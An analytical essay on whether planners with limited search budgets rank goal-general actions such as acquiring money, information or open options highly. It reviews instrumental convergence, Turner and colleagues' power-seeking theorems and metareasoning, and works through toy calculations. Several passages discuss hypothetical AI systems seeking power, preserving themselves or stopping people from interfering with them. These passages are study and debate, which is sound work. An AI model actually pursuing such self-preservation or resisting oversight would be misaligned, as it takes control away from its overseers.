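# Do planners with limited computing favor actions that serve many goals?

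## What it means for a planner to consider an action

A planner is any system that chooses its actions by working out in advance a sequence that should lead to a goal. People plan when they choose a route or think about changing careers, and chess programs and some robots plan too. *A Cognitive Science Approach To Improving Planning* (Hayes-Roth, 1981) uses a set of errands as its everyday example.

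A goal-general action helps with many different goals. Getting more money, better information or free time is goal-general, because almost anyone can use these things, whatever they want. A goal-specific action helps with the present goal and few others. Researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems would tend to take goal-general actions regardless of what they were built to do. Part of that disagreement is about how planning works, in both people and machines. A planner with limited computing can examine only a few of its available actions, and those few may not include the goal-general ones.

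### A day of errands

Suppose a man has six errands on a Saturday: collecting a prescription, posting a parcel, copying a key, returning a library book, buying a present and shopping for dinner. Walking to the pharmacy is goal-specific. But he might first withdraw cash, check the shops' opening hours, or arrange the morning so that the afternoon stays free. None of these completes an errand, but each could help with whatever he does that day. Each is also a detour, a step off the direct route to the present goal that uses time or resources now for a possible later gain. If he first aims to be in the high street by ten with the parcel packed, that intermediate state is a subgoal.

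Six errands can be done in 720 different orders. Adding a stop at the cash machine and a phone call about opening hours makes eight steps, with 40,320 possible orders. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that the possibilities in cooking a meal or finding a route grow explosively, as they do in chess, where each player has thirty-odd moves at every turn. Nobody evaluates all the possible sequences. A planner's search budget is the amount of computing it can do before it must act, and its candidates are the actions or subgoals it examines within that budget.

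A planner with limited computing can consider many actions at each step (breadth) or follow a few actions many steps ahead (depth). In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) studied how to divide a fixed number of samples over a very large tree of choices. They found that it is generally best to use few samples at each level in order to reach deeper levels. If that is right, a good search considers few actions at any one step, and its result depends heavily on which actions those are.

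People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), people had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every "gem" without passing through the same point twice. Some grids could be solved by heading for the nearest gem each time, while others required a plan that covered up to eight gems. The opening moves of the 65 participants in the analysis best matched a simulated planner that looked as far ahead as the problem required and no further. It makes sense to save effort this way, but the puzzles gave participants no reason to prepare for anything beyond the puzzle.

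Several devices help a planner make better use of limited computing. A heuristic is a quick estimate or rule that guides where a search looks first, such as "start with the nearest shop". *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* describes how a heuristic can substitute for the value of a position, in a board game for instance, or determine when to abandon a line of thought. A learned prior is a trained system's estimate, made before any search, of how promising each action is. The man in the errands example has something similar after years of Saturday errands, since the pharmacy comes to mind at once as a place to start and the cash machine may not. A planner can also use cached values, which are stored estimates of how good an action has been on average over past situations. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* uses them for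 the parts of the tree it leaves unexplored.

Pruning means dropping actions or lines of play without examining them further. The man prunes when he thinks of the shopping centre across town, remembers the traffic, and drops the idea without considering what he could do there. Pruning saves effort, but it sometimes discards the best plan.

### Proposal, evaluation and selection

In most experiments on decisions, people choose from a list of options they are given. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, argue that people rarely get such a list in everyday life. Someone who has just missed a train must think of ways to spend the wait before choosing one. They therefore treat option generation as a separate stage, before evaluation and choice. In proposal, a planner picks a few candidates from all possible actions. In evaluation,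 it works out what each candidate would lead to, and in selection, it chooses among the candidates it has examined.

Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of an action that a person is considering but has not yet decided on. Someone who plans to see a painting tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, has generated an option that cannot succeed. Options differ from goals and plans in that proposing an action does not involve any intention to carry it out. Kalis and colleagues reached these definitions by conceptual analysis, with few experiments to draw on. They acknowledge that generating and evaluating options overlap, since some evaluation may already be under way as an option comes to mind.

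The separation matters because an action can be ruled out or missed at different stages. Suppose the man proposes drawing cash, then rejects the idea because he recalls that every shop on his list takes cards. Suppose also that the key cutter closes at noon on Saturdays. A one-minute call would have saved him a wasted trip, but he never proposed it. In both cases, an observer would see him go straight to his errands. So not seeing someone take a goal-general action is poor evidence about whether they considered it.

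Huys and colleagues found that people sometimes stop evaluating a good plan partway through. Their subjects moved between six states by pressing one of two buttons, two to eight times per problem, and each move won or lost points. A few moves carried a large loss, which in some versions led to an even larger gain. In a three-move problem, subjects accepted the loss to reach the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain. A model that searched every sequence to its end predicted 77% of choices. The best model, which predicted 91%, stopped searching more readily after a large loss and included a learned preference for states that had usually led to good results. Subjects cut their searches short after large losses even in the groups where doing so lost them points. A goal-general action also brings a loss before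 a benefit, though spending ten minutes at a cash machine is a much milder loss than the ones in this experiment.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The best-known argument that very different agents will take the same goal-general actions is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it helps bring about something else. According to the thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources.

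Bostrom adds qualifications that apply directly to the errands. Information that could not change any decision is worth nothing, so a planner has no reason to ring a shop that never closes to check its hours. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent that can't gather resources easily may often do better not to try. He says that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. A planner that can look at five candidate actions before it must act differs a good deal from that superintelligence.

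Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that attaining any of several values would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. Bostrom asserts the first and infers the second from it. Thorstad argues that this inference is unsafe because agents have several goals at once. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. His main target is the stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

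Limited search is another reason the two claims can differ. The man with the errands has no objection to phoning the key cutter, and the call would serve his goals, but he doesn't make it because it was never among the actions he considered. Goal Realization can be true of an action for every goal a planner might have, even if the planner never pursues that action.

### The theorem on preserving options

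Keeping options open is not on Bostrom's list, but it is part of the debate largely because of a mathematical result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. The model has a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between states, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward, with later reward discounted at a fixed rate.

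For example, a man can catch the last bus home or stay in town, where he could end the day at the cinema or at a friend's flat. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Going home is best in two of them and staying in town is best in four, because two of the three endings are in town.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, and each opens a set of futures that the agent can reach only by taking that action now. Suppose also that the first action's set includes a copy of the second's, once we relabel the states. Turner and colleagues proved that if we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, the first action is optimal under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. In this sense, preserving options tends to be optimal for most reward functions.

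They also define the power of a state $s$, as the average value an agent could obtain from there over a range of reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $V^*_R$ is the value of following the best policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes credit for already being in the state, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite. An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because the state with more options is a detour for most goals.

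Thorstad objects to counting permutations of an agent's values. An agent maximises the values it has, regardless of what would be best under most permutations of them. For example, an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most permutations would make another action best. The count might matter if the agent could easily have ended up with different values, but that depends on how it learned them, and the model doesn't include learning. Similarly, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations under which a crime is best, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

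I think this is a fair hit on the theorem as a prediction about any particular agent.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* is a post about an earlier version of their result. In a 2023 note on the post, Turner called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the idea that power is a convergent goal, but acknowledges that in many situations no notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the convergence does not help predict what the agent will do.

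A more basic difficulty in applying the theorem to a planner with limited computing is that it describes optimal policies, which are the result of completed planning. The model leaves out the time it takes to find such a policy and the number of candidates a planner examines on the way. The theorem therefore concerns an action's value after complete evaluation and has no bearing on which actions a limited search would propose.

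Which action keeps an agent's options open depends on which options the agent can find. Turner and colleagues note that a person would pick the winning lottery ticket under some policy, but that it seems wrong to say the person has the power to win. They then describe an agent that can go left, where two end states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. On the right, all but two of an astronomical number of actions lead to the same end state, and only one action leads to each of the other two. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two. The right offers more power by the formal definition, but this agent can do more from the left because it can find both end states there.

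In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and required only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning roughly that swapping its rewards around can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. Many procedures qualify, including one that picks a final outcome at random and then follows a policy that reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. The tendency to choose from the larger set disappears when a system cannot find its way to those outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, far more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it, but the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave, whatever reward it is given in the paper's set-up.

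Two rival claims remain about planners that cannot examine every action. One is that goal-general actions rank high among the candidates, even when each payoff is small, because they help with many goals. The other is that these actions are wasteful detours from the present goal, so a limited search is right to skip them.

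## The case that broadly useful actions rank high

The argument for ranking broadly useful actions high is that planners can reuse them. A planner usually faces many goals in the same surroundings, and whatever helped with one is often worth trying on the next. If it can't examine everything, it seems sensible to look first at what has helped before. Three posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk, make this case in different ways. None reports an experiment, so the case rests on arguments and examples.

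### Searching by constraints

The fullest account is johnswentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He opens with Benito, whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbors' complaints about a party. People can evidently take on almost any goal and work out how to reach it. He calls the part of this ability that finds plans general-purpose search. It takes any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it.

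johnswentworth thinks people mostly don't plan by "babble and prune", a common picture of search in which a planner produces many candidate plans and throws out the bad ones. The example given is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper has a dozen stores to choose from, so one will be near wherever she is, and she can choose the location later. But her calendar is nearly full, so she checks it early to settle the time. Frozen food must go straight home, which points to the end of the day and a store near her last appointment. She hardly compares any complete plans, because she starts with the taut constraint, the one that rules out most plans, and leaves the slack ones, which are easy to satisfy, for later.

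Starting with the calendar works equally well for planning a meeting, a vacation, a workout or a trip to the movies, but it would help little if the person had plenty of free time. His other example is a route-finding heuristic, which is to first explore the roads that lead closest to the destination in a straight line. It comes from relaxing the problem, which means solving an easier version with some constraints removed, such as the walls in a maze. The heuristic works for most pairs of towns, but badly in some landscapes. He concludes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

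His explanation is that an environment imposes stable constraints on everyone in it, whatever they want. People can move only so fast and carry only so much, and they have limited time and money. He adds that, because of instrumental convergence, "it will very often be the same few constraints which are rate-limiting". If a shortage of time or money holds up most plans, an action that frees either one is a natural candidate for most of them.

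However, a heuristic that works for every goal can still favor different actions for different goals. A driver going from Birmingham to Leeds and one going from Birmingham to Cardiff can both use the straight-line rule, but it sends them in nearly opposite directions. The rule also ranks detours low, because a detour usually leads away from the destination. The calendar rule fits the view better because it prompts a goal-general action, looking at the calendar, which gathers information with little effort. But the shopper then fits her trip into the free time she already has, and the rule gives her no reason to make more by cancelling a meeting or hiring a cleaner. A planner that notices a shortage can respond by economising as well as by acquiring more.

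johnswentworth also makes a claim about stored solutions. Unlike a cached value, a stored solution is a worked-out answer to a subproblem. Some subproblems come up on the way to many different goals, so a planner that keeps the answers can search faster for all of those goals. (Computer scientists have studied how much effort this saves, with proofs as well as tests.) He does not count stored solutions as heuristics, because they mostly speed up a search without steering it.

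In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq disagreed. He thinks using stored solutions is an instance of a very general heuristic of finding the most closely related problem that looks easy, either because it has fewer constraints or because the planner already knows the answer. If stored solutions only save work, then knowing how to raise cash makes that action less work to evaluate, but doesn't make the planner more likely to propose it. If Bushnaq is right, planners lean towards subproblems they can already solve, and they may propose familiar actions that serve many goals more often than the payoffs justify.

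Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked where the first rough ideas come from, since some guessing seems unavoidable. johnswentworth answered that guessing is fine once the problem is small. In a large problem, so few of the possibilities are solutions that guesses almost never find one, so most of the work is breaking the large problem into small ones. On this account, a planner first chooses which constraint to deal with and only later compares particular actions.

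johnswentworth expects trained AI systems to search in a similar way to people, because training tends to find compact solutions, and a few general tools take up less room than a special one for each problem. Ivan Vendrov doubted the argument from compactness, but wrote that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting this kind of search. Another reason, from Thane Ruthenis, is that agents in the real world keep meeting situations for which they could not have memorised a response.

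### Subtasks that many goals share

*Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) argues for a bolder version of the view. The post starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which every algorithm does equally well on average over all possible tasks. This applies even to a program that gets every sum right, because the set of all possible tasks includes some that deduct a point for each correct sum, and these cancel out the tasks that reward correct sums. Arithmetic is useful because, in real life, people need correct sums far more often than wrong ones.

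tailcalled generalises from this. If tasks had nothing in common, no method would be useful for more than one of them, and general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. In the post's words, "General intelligence is possible because solving real-world problems requires solving common subtasks". Many strategies require resources, so gaining resources is a step in many strategies. Instrumental convergence is then one case of a wider pattern, which also includes methods of computation, such as multiplying large matrices.

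This is a good argument that capable systems will have skills that serve many goals. tailcalled infers that almost any highly capable system will be good at getting power. But a system can be good at getting power without considering it on a given occasion, just as a locksmith doesn't consider opening every locked door they pass.

Logan Zoellner objected that the post explained general intelligence incorrectly. He gave the example of winning at Go and factoring large integers, which share no subgoals, on an abstract computer with no resources to acquire. He argued that instrumental convergence is irrelevant there, but that an algorithm that assumes simple patterns are more likely would still do better than one that sampled every possible method and kept the best. He concluded that simplicity is at the root of intelligence.

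tailcalled replied that there is plenty of sharing within Go. Games start from the same position, and patterns recur, such as the "ladder", in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. Simple rules also determine the winner of any finished game. None of this helps with factoring, so the theory predicts that people will use quite different algorithms for the two tasks, as they do. The tasks do have one subgoal in common, which is having a lot of computing power.

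The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Some pairs of goals share more than others, and playing Go and factoring numbers share almost nothing that a program could act on while doing either. A Go program choosing its next move can't buy a faster processor. Gaining computing power is an aim that serves many goals only for a planner that can act outside the game.

### When no direct action is in sight

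The posts by johnswentworth and tailcalled explain why different goals share steps. Kumar and Kokotajlo (2021) consider when a planner should take such a step in *P₂B*, which stands for "Plan to P₂B Better", a recursive name for the policy of acting now to plan better later. A planner that sees no obvious action or sequence of actions that would reach its goal can "pass the buck to something else, typically your future self", by doing something that leaves this future self closer to the goal or better able to approach it.

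Their everyday example is someone walking through a building while looking at a phone. This person doesn't know where the door handle is, so they can't plan to grab it. Glancing up gives them information they will need a moment later. Kumar and Kokotajlo argue that all the familiar instrumental goals work this way. Self-preservation keeps the planner going, learning makes it better at planning, and resources give it more effective actions to choose from.

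This argument applies directly to limited search. A planner that can look only a few steps ahead will often find no plan that reaches the goal, so it has to compare unfinished plans. It may then make sense to prefer the one that ends with more money or better information, since these would help with whatever way of finishing it later finds. One commenter described reading textbooks when their research had no obvious next step.

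Kumar and Kokotajlo say that a planner should take obvious direct actions towards its goal whenever there are any, because one that only ever improved its position would never achieve anything. The man with six errands knows where the pharmacy is, so *P₂B* gives him no reason to visit a cash machine first. A reply in the comments goes further and recommends, for almost any goal, focusing mostly on better planning and giving the goal itself only a little occasional thought. This advice is more plausible for a goal like curing a disease than for one like collecting a prescription.

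The definitions are also too broad. Kumar and Kokotajlo concede that these definitions make the main claim nearly true by definition. Their list of ways to give a planner better options includes taking steps in an ordinary plan towards the goal. On that reading, walking towards the pharmacy counts as improving one's position, just as withdrawing cash does. The maxim therefore covers both goal-specific and goal-general actions and can't predict which will rank higher.

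They also describe how a goal-general action could keep a high rank after it stops being useful. Planners save effort by replacing parts of their reasoning with heuristics, and an agent that does this may come to pursue an aim such as acquiring money for its own sake. It would then propose ways to get money without checking whether money helps with the present goal.

### Ten goals and one general action

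None of the posts calculates how high an action that serves many goals should rank. Suppose a planner faces ten goals equally often. Each goal has one specific action, worth 10 for that goal and 0 for the rest. One general action is worth 3 for every goal. These are net values.

Suppose also that the planner ignores its present goal when proposing actions and ranks them by their average value across goals. Each specific action averages 10/10 = 1, and the general action averages 3. The general action ranks first, even though every goal has a specific action worth more than three times as much. Cached values produce this kind of ranking, and psychologists have tested whether people's first ideas follow it.

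Now let the ranking give a weight $q$ to an action's value for the present goal and the remaining weight, $1-q$, to its average value. The scores are:

$$\text{right specific action} = 10q + (1-q)\times 1 = 1+9q$$

$$\text{general action} = 3q + 3(1-q) = 3$$

$$\text{any other specific action} = 0 + (1-q)\times 1 = 1-q$$

| Weight on the present goal | Right specific action | General action | Each other specific action |
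|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2/9 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The right specific action ranks first once $1+9q$ exceeds 3, or when $q$ is greater than 2/9. So even a modest weight on the goal is enough to move the general action out of first place. But the general action never falls below second, however much weight the goal gets, so a planner that examines two candidates will always examine it.

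In this example, the planner regularly considers the general action but seldom chooses it. When both actions are on the list, it compares 10 with 3 and takes the specific one. It chooses the general action only if the specific one is unavailable or has less than a 30% chance of working, which is close to the situation that *P₂B* describes.

The size of the search budget matters as well. Suppose proposal ignores the goal, but selection can recognise the best action on the list. If the planner examines $k$ specific actions chosen at random, it has a $k$ in 10 chance of including the right one, so it gets $k$ on average. If it gives one of those places to the general action, it gets 10 when the right specific action is among the other $k-1$, and 3 otherwise:

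$$10\times\frac{k-1}{10} + 3\left(1-\frac{k-1}{10}\right) = 3+0.7(k-1)$$

With one place on the list, the general action gives 3 and a random specific action gives 1. With seven places, a list that includes the general action gives 7.2, against 7 for a list without it. With eight, including it is slightly worse, at 7.9 against 8. The smaller the budget, the stronger the case for examining the general action, provided the planner proposes actions without regard to the goal.

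### How small the payoff can be

The view also says that goal-general actions rank high even when each payoff is small. Let $v$ be the general action's payoff for every goal. Let $V$ be a specific action's payoff for the one goal it serves, and let $p$ be how often that goal comes up. The specific action is worth $V$ in a fraction $p$ of situations and nothing in the others, so its average value is $pV$. The general action's average is $v$. Under a ranking that ignores the goal, the general action therefore comes out ahead only if

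$$v > pV$$

In the example, $pV$ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so a general action with a payoff of 3 ranks above all ten specific actions. If its payoff were 0.5, it would rank last of the eleven.

Whether 0.5 is too small depends on the range of goals. With a hundred equally frequent goals, $pV$ falls to 0.1, so a payoff of 0.5 is large enough. But if one goal takes up half of the planner's time, $pV$ for that goal's specific action is 5, and even a general payoff of 3 is too small. The action must also actually serve many goals. One worth 3 for two goals out of ten, and nothing for the rest, has an average value of only 0.6.

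Paying attention to the goal can raise the rank of a general action with a small payoff, because it lowers the scores of irrelevant specific actions. In the example, those actions score $1-q$, so the general action worth 0.5 overtakes them once $q$ exceeds 0.5 and ranks second, behind the right specific action.

The general action ranks second only if each goal has just one good specific action. Suppose a goal has three, worth 10, 9 and 8 for that goal and nothing for the others. When the planner attends fully to the goal, these take the first three places and the general action, worth 3, comes fourth. A planner that examines only three candidates then never considers it, just as someone who can think of three nearby pharmacies may never think of the cash machine. The general action drops to fourth once $q$ exceeds about 0.31, because the action worth 8 scores $0.8+7.2q$, which passes 3 at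 that point, and the other two pass 3 sooner.

### From a general aim to a particular action

The example treats the general action as a single step with a known payoff. tailcalled grants that "Acquire resources" is not a primitive action and needs a lot of supporting thought. A person has to choose a specific way to do it, such as withdrawing cash, selling a bicycle or asking for overtime. Each option has its own drawbacks and can fail, and working out which to try uses part of the search budget. If accounting for that work lowered the general action's payoff in the example by 2, from 3 to 1, it would be no better than the average value of a specific action.

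Stored solutions are the best answer to this difficulty. Most adults can withdraw cash with hardly any planning, so doing it takes little effort beyond the trip. The view is therefore most convincing for routine goal-general actions. An ambitious one, such as starting a business to fund another project, needs a lot of planning before anyone can tell how useful it is.

The argument from constraints does not favor resources in every case, either. In an earlier post, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), johnswentworth described a medieval bookmaker who needs 12 sheepskins and 30 days of a copyist's work for each book. If he has only 12 skins, he can make only one book, however many copyists he hires. Louis XV of France had enormous wealth and power but died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer immunised his wife and children with cowpox. Many people offered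 remedies, and the king could not tell which one worked.

Judging from his own experience and that of people he knew, johnswentworth thought that knowledge starts to replace money as the main constraint at an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Past a certain point, he wrote, more wealth is no longer a very useful instrumental goal. The value of getting money, which was 3 in the ten-goal example, would therefore be high while lack of money held up most plans and fall towards zero as money became plentiful. A planner that relied on a value cached when it had less money would keep ranking money too high.

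Erik Jenner raised a similar point about quantity in the comments on tailcalled's post. An AI system building advanced nanotechnology would need physical resources and computing for its experiments. Acquiring far more, or stopping people from interfering, might further raise its chance of success, but the task doesn't require either. tailcalled partly agreed, and thought it more useful to work out which kinds of power-seeking to limit. A planner with limited computing may do well to consider acquiring the first few resources, but later ones add little.

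Once a planner has plenty of money, the next thing it lacks may be useful for fewer goals. Knowing about cowpox would have saved Louis XV from smallpox, but it would not have helped with a poor harvest. johnswentworth points out that some knowledge applies widely. Calculus is useful in many fields, and understanding capacitors helps explain the electrically charged membranes of cells. But such subjects take months or years to learn, so they will seldom be worth learning for a single goal that the planner must reach soon.

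## The case that broadly useful actions are detours to skip

The case for skipping actions that serve many goals is that a planner must use computing to consider them and then time and effort to take them. A planner with limited computing is right not to consider how to get money, information or open options if the thinking would take more computing than its likely benefit justifies, even though these things may well help with most goals.

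### The value of computation

This view rests on rational metareasoning, the theory of how an agent should decide what to think about and when to stop. Its standard source is Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1968 using it to control a chess program's search.

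Thinking about a candidate is useful only if it might change what the planner does. The value of a computation is therefore the expected improvement in the final choice, minus the cost of the computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a planner with beliefs $b$, which determine how much utility $U(a)$ it expects from each action $a$. A computation $c$ changes those beliefs to $b'$, and the planner can't know in advance what $b'$ will be. In symbols:

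$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the value of the action that looks best after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible results. The second is the value of the action that looks best now. The planner performs the computation with the highest value, or acts if no computation has a value above zero. If the man with six errands would walk to the pharmacy first whatever he concluded about the cash machine, the first two terms are equal, and thinking about the cash machine only wastes time.

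*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written around 1990, applies the rule to the board game Othello. Russell calls a position irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could alter which move currently looks best. His program skipped irrelevant positions and examined others only while the expected benefit outweighed the computation required. It won six of eight games against a standard program that looked six moves ahead, examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the computation used to choose which positions to examine.

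Metareasoning, or deciding which computations to run, can itself take too much computing. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes the optimal choice of computations as intractable and proposes a way for a system to learn an approximation. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none when the planner already reasons well, because it reaches the same solution with more computation. A planner that calculated the value of every possible computation would use up its search time on those calculations. In practice it needs a rough rule for what to ignore, and an obvious one is to ignore whatever does not lead towards the goal.

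But rough rules make mistakes, and one common mistake is a bias against goal-general actions. The formula above assumes that the planner will act immediately after the computation. A fuller definition, which *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) takes from Russell and Wefald, also counts the benefit of any thinking that follows. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step formula favors more thinking, so does the best possible policy, but the reverse doesn't hold. A planner using the one-step formula tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a choice. The man may see that cash would help at the market but not think that's enough reason to fetch any. He might need to notice three or four uses before the trip looked worthwhile, and a planner that judges each thought separately would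 give up before then.

### A detour that takes two steps

Suppose a planner already has a direct route to its goal. It could first take a 2-step detour that has a 50% chance of working. If the detour works, it saves half a step on each of $m$ later subgoals. The planner can compute beforehand whether the detour will work, but doing so counts as 0.3 of a step.

If the planner learns that the detour works, it can take it and save $0.5m-2$ steps overall. If it learns that the detour doesn't work, it keeps to the direct route and saves nothing. The expected net gain from examining the detour is therefore:

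$$0.5(0.5m-2)-0.3$$

If computing carries no penalty, the last term is zero and the detour is worthwhile from $m=5$ later subgoals, where the expected gain is 0.25 of a step. If computing is penalized, examining the detour gives a net loss of 0.05 at $m=5$ and is worthwhile only from $m=6$, where the net gain is 0.2.

At $m=5$, the planner with limited computing is right not to look for detours. A detour would save it half a step half the time, for an average gain of 0.25 steps. But the planner can find those cases only by looking every time, at a penalty of 0.3 steps. It would therefore do worse if it always looked, even though skipping a useful detour may look like a mistake.

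Hay and colleagues proved a general version of this result. On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the planner's average gain from learning everything relevant for free, divided by the penalty for one computation. At $m=5$ this limit is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. Examining the detour takes at least one computation, so the best policy performs none. The limit applies only to the average, and a sensible planner can sometimes incur more in penalties than the decision is worth. For example, if two simulations give opposite results, the planner is as uncertain as when it started, and another simulation may be worth as much as the first one was.

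The formula for the detour holds up to $m=8$. Beyond that, the detour is worth taking without a check, because it adds 2 steps and saves $0.25m$ on average. A check then helps only by avoiding those 2 steps in the half of cases where the detour fails, so it saves an average of 1 step however large $m$ becomes. If a check took more than 1 step, the planner should never make one. It should skip the detour when there are fewer than eight later subgoals and take it when there are more.

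### How the break-even point moves

In the example, the savings all arrive in full and cost nothing to keep. Real detours are often less generous.

A detour may not be worth taking if the task ends early. Suppose a detour adds 2 steps and would help with ten later subgoals, but the task ends after three. The detour then saves at most 1.5 steps, so even a planner with unlimited computing should skip it. A planner that can only plan three subgoals ahead will also skip it, but that may be a mistake if the task continues.

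The planner might also discount later savings. If a saving on the first later subgoal counts for 90% of its full value, a saving on the second for 81%, and so on, the detour is worth examining once $m$ reaches 9. If each saving keeps only 80% of the value of the one before, the total approaches 2 steps but never reaches it, so the detour is never worth examining, however many subgoals it would help with.

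Upkeep has a similar effect, because a planner that acquires a tool may have to carry, store or repair it. If upkeep takes 0.2 of a step per subgoal, the tool saves only 0.3 of a step on each, and the break-even point again rises to nine subgoals. If upkeep takes half a step per subgoal, the tool saves nothing.

| Version of the example | Detour pays with free computing | Worth examining at a cost of 0.3 |
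|---|---|---|
| Original | from 5 subgoals | from 6 |
| Each later saving worth 10% less | from 6 | from 9 |
| Each later saving worth 20% less | never | never |
| Upkeep of 0.2 per subgoal | from 7 | from 9 |
| Result reused on two or more tasks | from 5 | from 5 |

Reuse, in the last row, favors the other side. Suppose the planner faces $n$ similar tasks and one check settles whether the detour works for all of them. It pays 0.3 once, and its expected net gain is:

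$$0.5n(0.5m-2)-0.3$$

With five subgoals per task, two tasks are enough to make the check worthwhile, with a net gain of 0.2. A planner that considers only its current task will therefore skip checks that it should make. With four subgoals per task, reusing the check doesn't help, because even a detour that works only breaks even. But if the planner keeps what it acquired, the subgoals of all its tasks count together, so three tasks with two subgoals each bring $m$ to six. johnswentworth argued that the constraints people face stay much the same from one goal to the next. To the extent that he is right, many evaluations can be reused, although storing and finding them again also takes computing.

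Hay and colleagues changed a program that plays the board game Go so that it stopped simulating games when another simulation seemed unlikely to improve its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it beat the ordinary version in up to 64% of games. Both programs could reuse the results of simulations from earlier moves. When the researchers switched reuse off in both, the program that stopped early won even more often. Stopping early is therefore a bigger advantage when the results of thinking are good for only one decision. However, it also gathered a resource, since any later move could use the saved simulations.

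### What the view depends on

The case for skipping broadly useful actions holds only if taking them has a real downside now, their benefit is small or distant, and the planner can recognise a good direct action with little computation.

Some goal-general actions, such as glancing at a clock, take almost no effort. If the detour in the example took half a step, checking whether to take it would save the planner at most 0.25 of a step, which is less than the effort of checking. The planner should therefore take the detour without checking whenever at least three later subgoals could benefit. The same reasoning supports taking short detours out of habit.

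The penalty for looking also matters only if the benefit is small enough. A penalty of 0.3 changes the decision when there are five later subgoals but would not when there are twenty.

The premise about direct actions is easy to overlook because the example gives the planner a direct route without any search. If the planner had no direct route to start with, and its best alternative were a guess that wastes one step on average, the detour would be worth examining with at least four later subgoals, rather than at least six. *P₂B* describes this situation, where the planner sees no direct action. Recognising a direct action can also take work, as when someone is trying to cure a disease.

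In an example from Hay and colleagues, the action a planner should investigate depends on the alternatives. A gamble is worth either 1.5 or −1.5, and a steadier action is worth either 1.75 or 0.25, with even odds in each case. A third action has a known value. The planner can find out what the gamble or the steadier action is worth, but each investigation reduces its payoff by 0.2. If the known action is very poor, the planner should investigate the gamble. The steadier action already looks better on average, and even if it turned out to be worth only 0.25, the planner would have nothing better to switch to. But if the known action is worth 1, the planner should investigate the steadier action, because it could switch to the known action if the steadier one turned out to be worth 0.25.

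So an action's priority for consideration is not fixed. This makes it hard to claim that actions serving many goals generally deserve high priority, and equally hard to justify always ignoring them.

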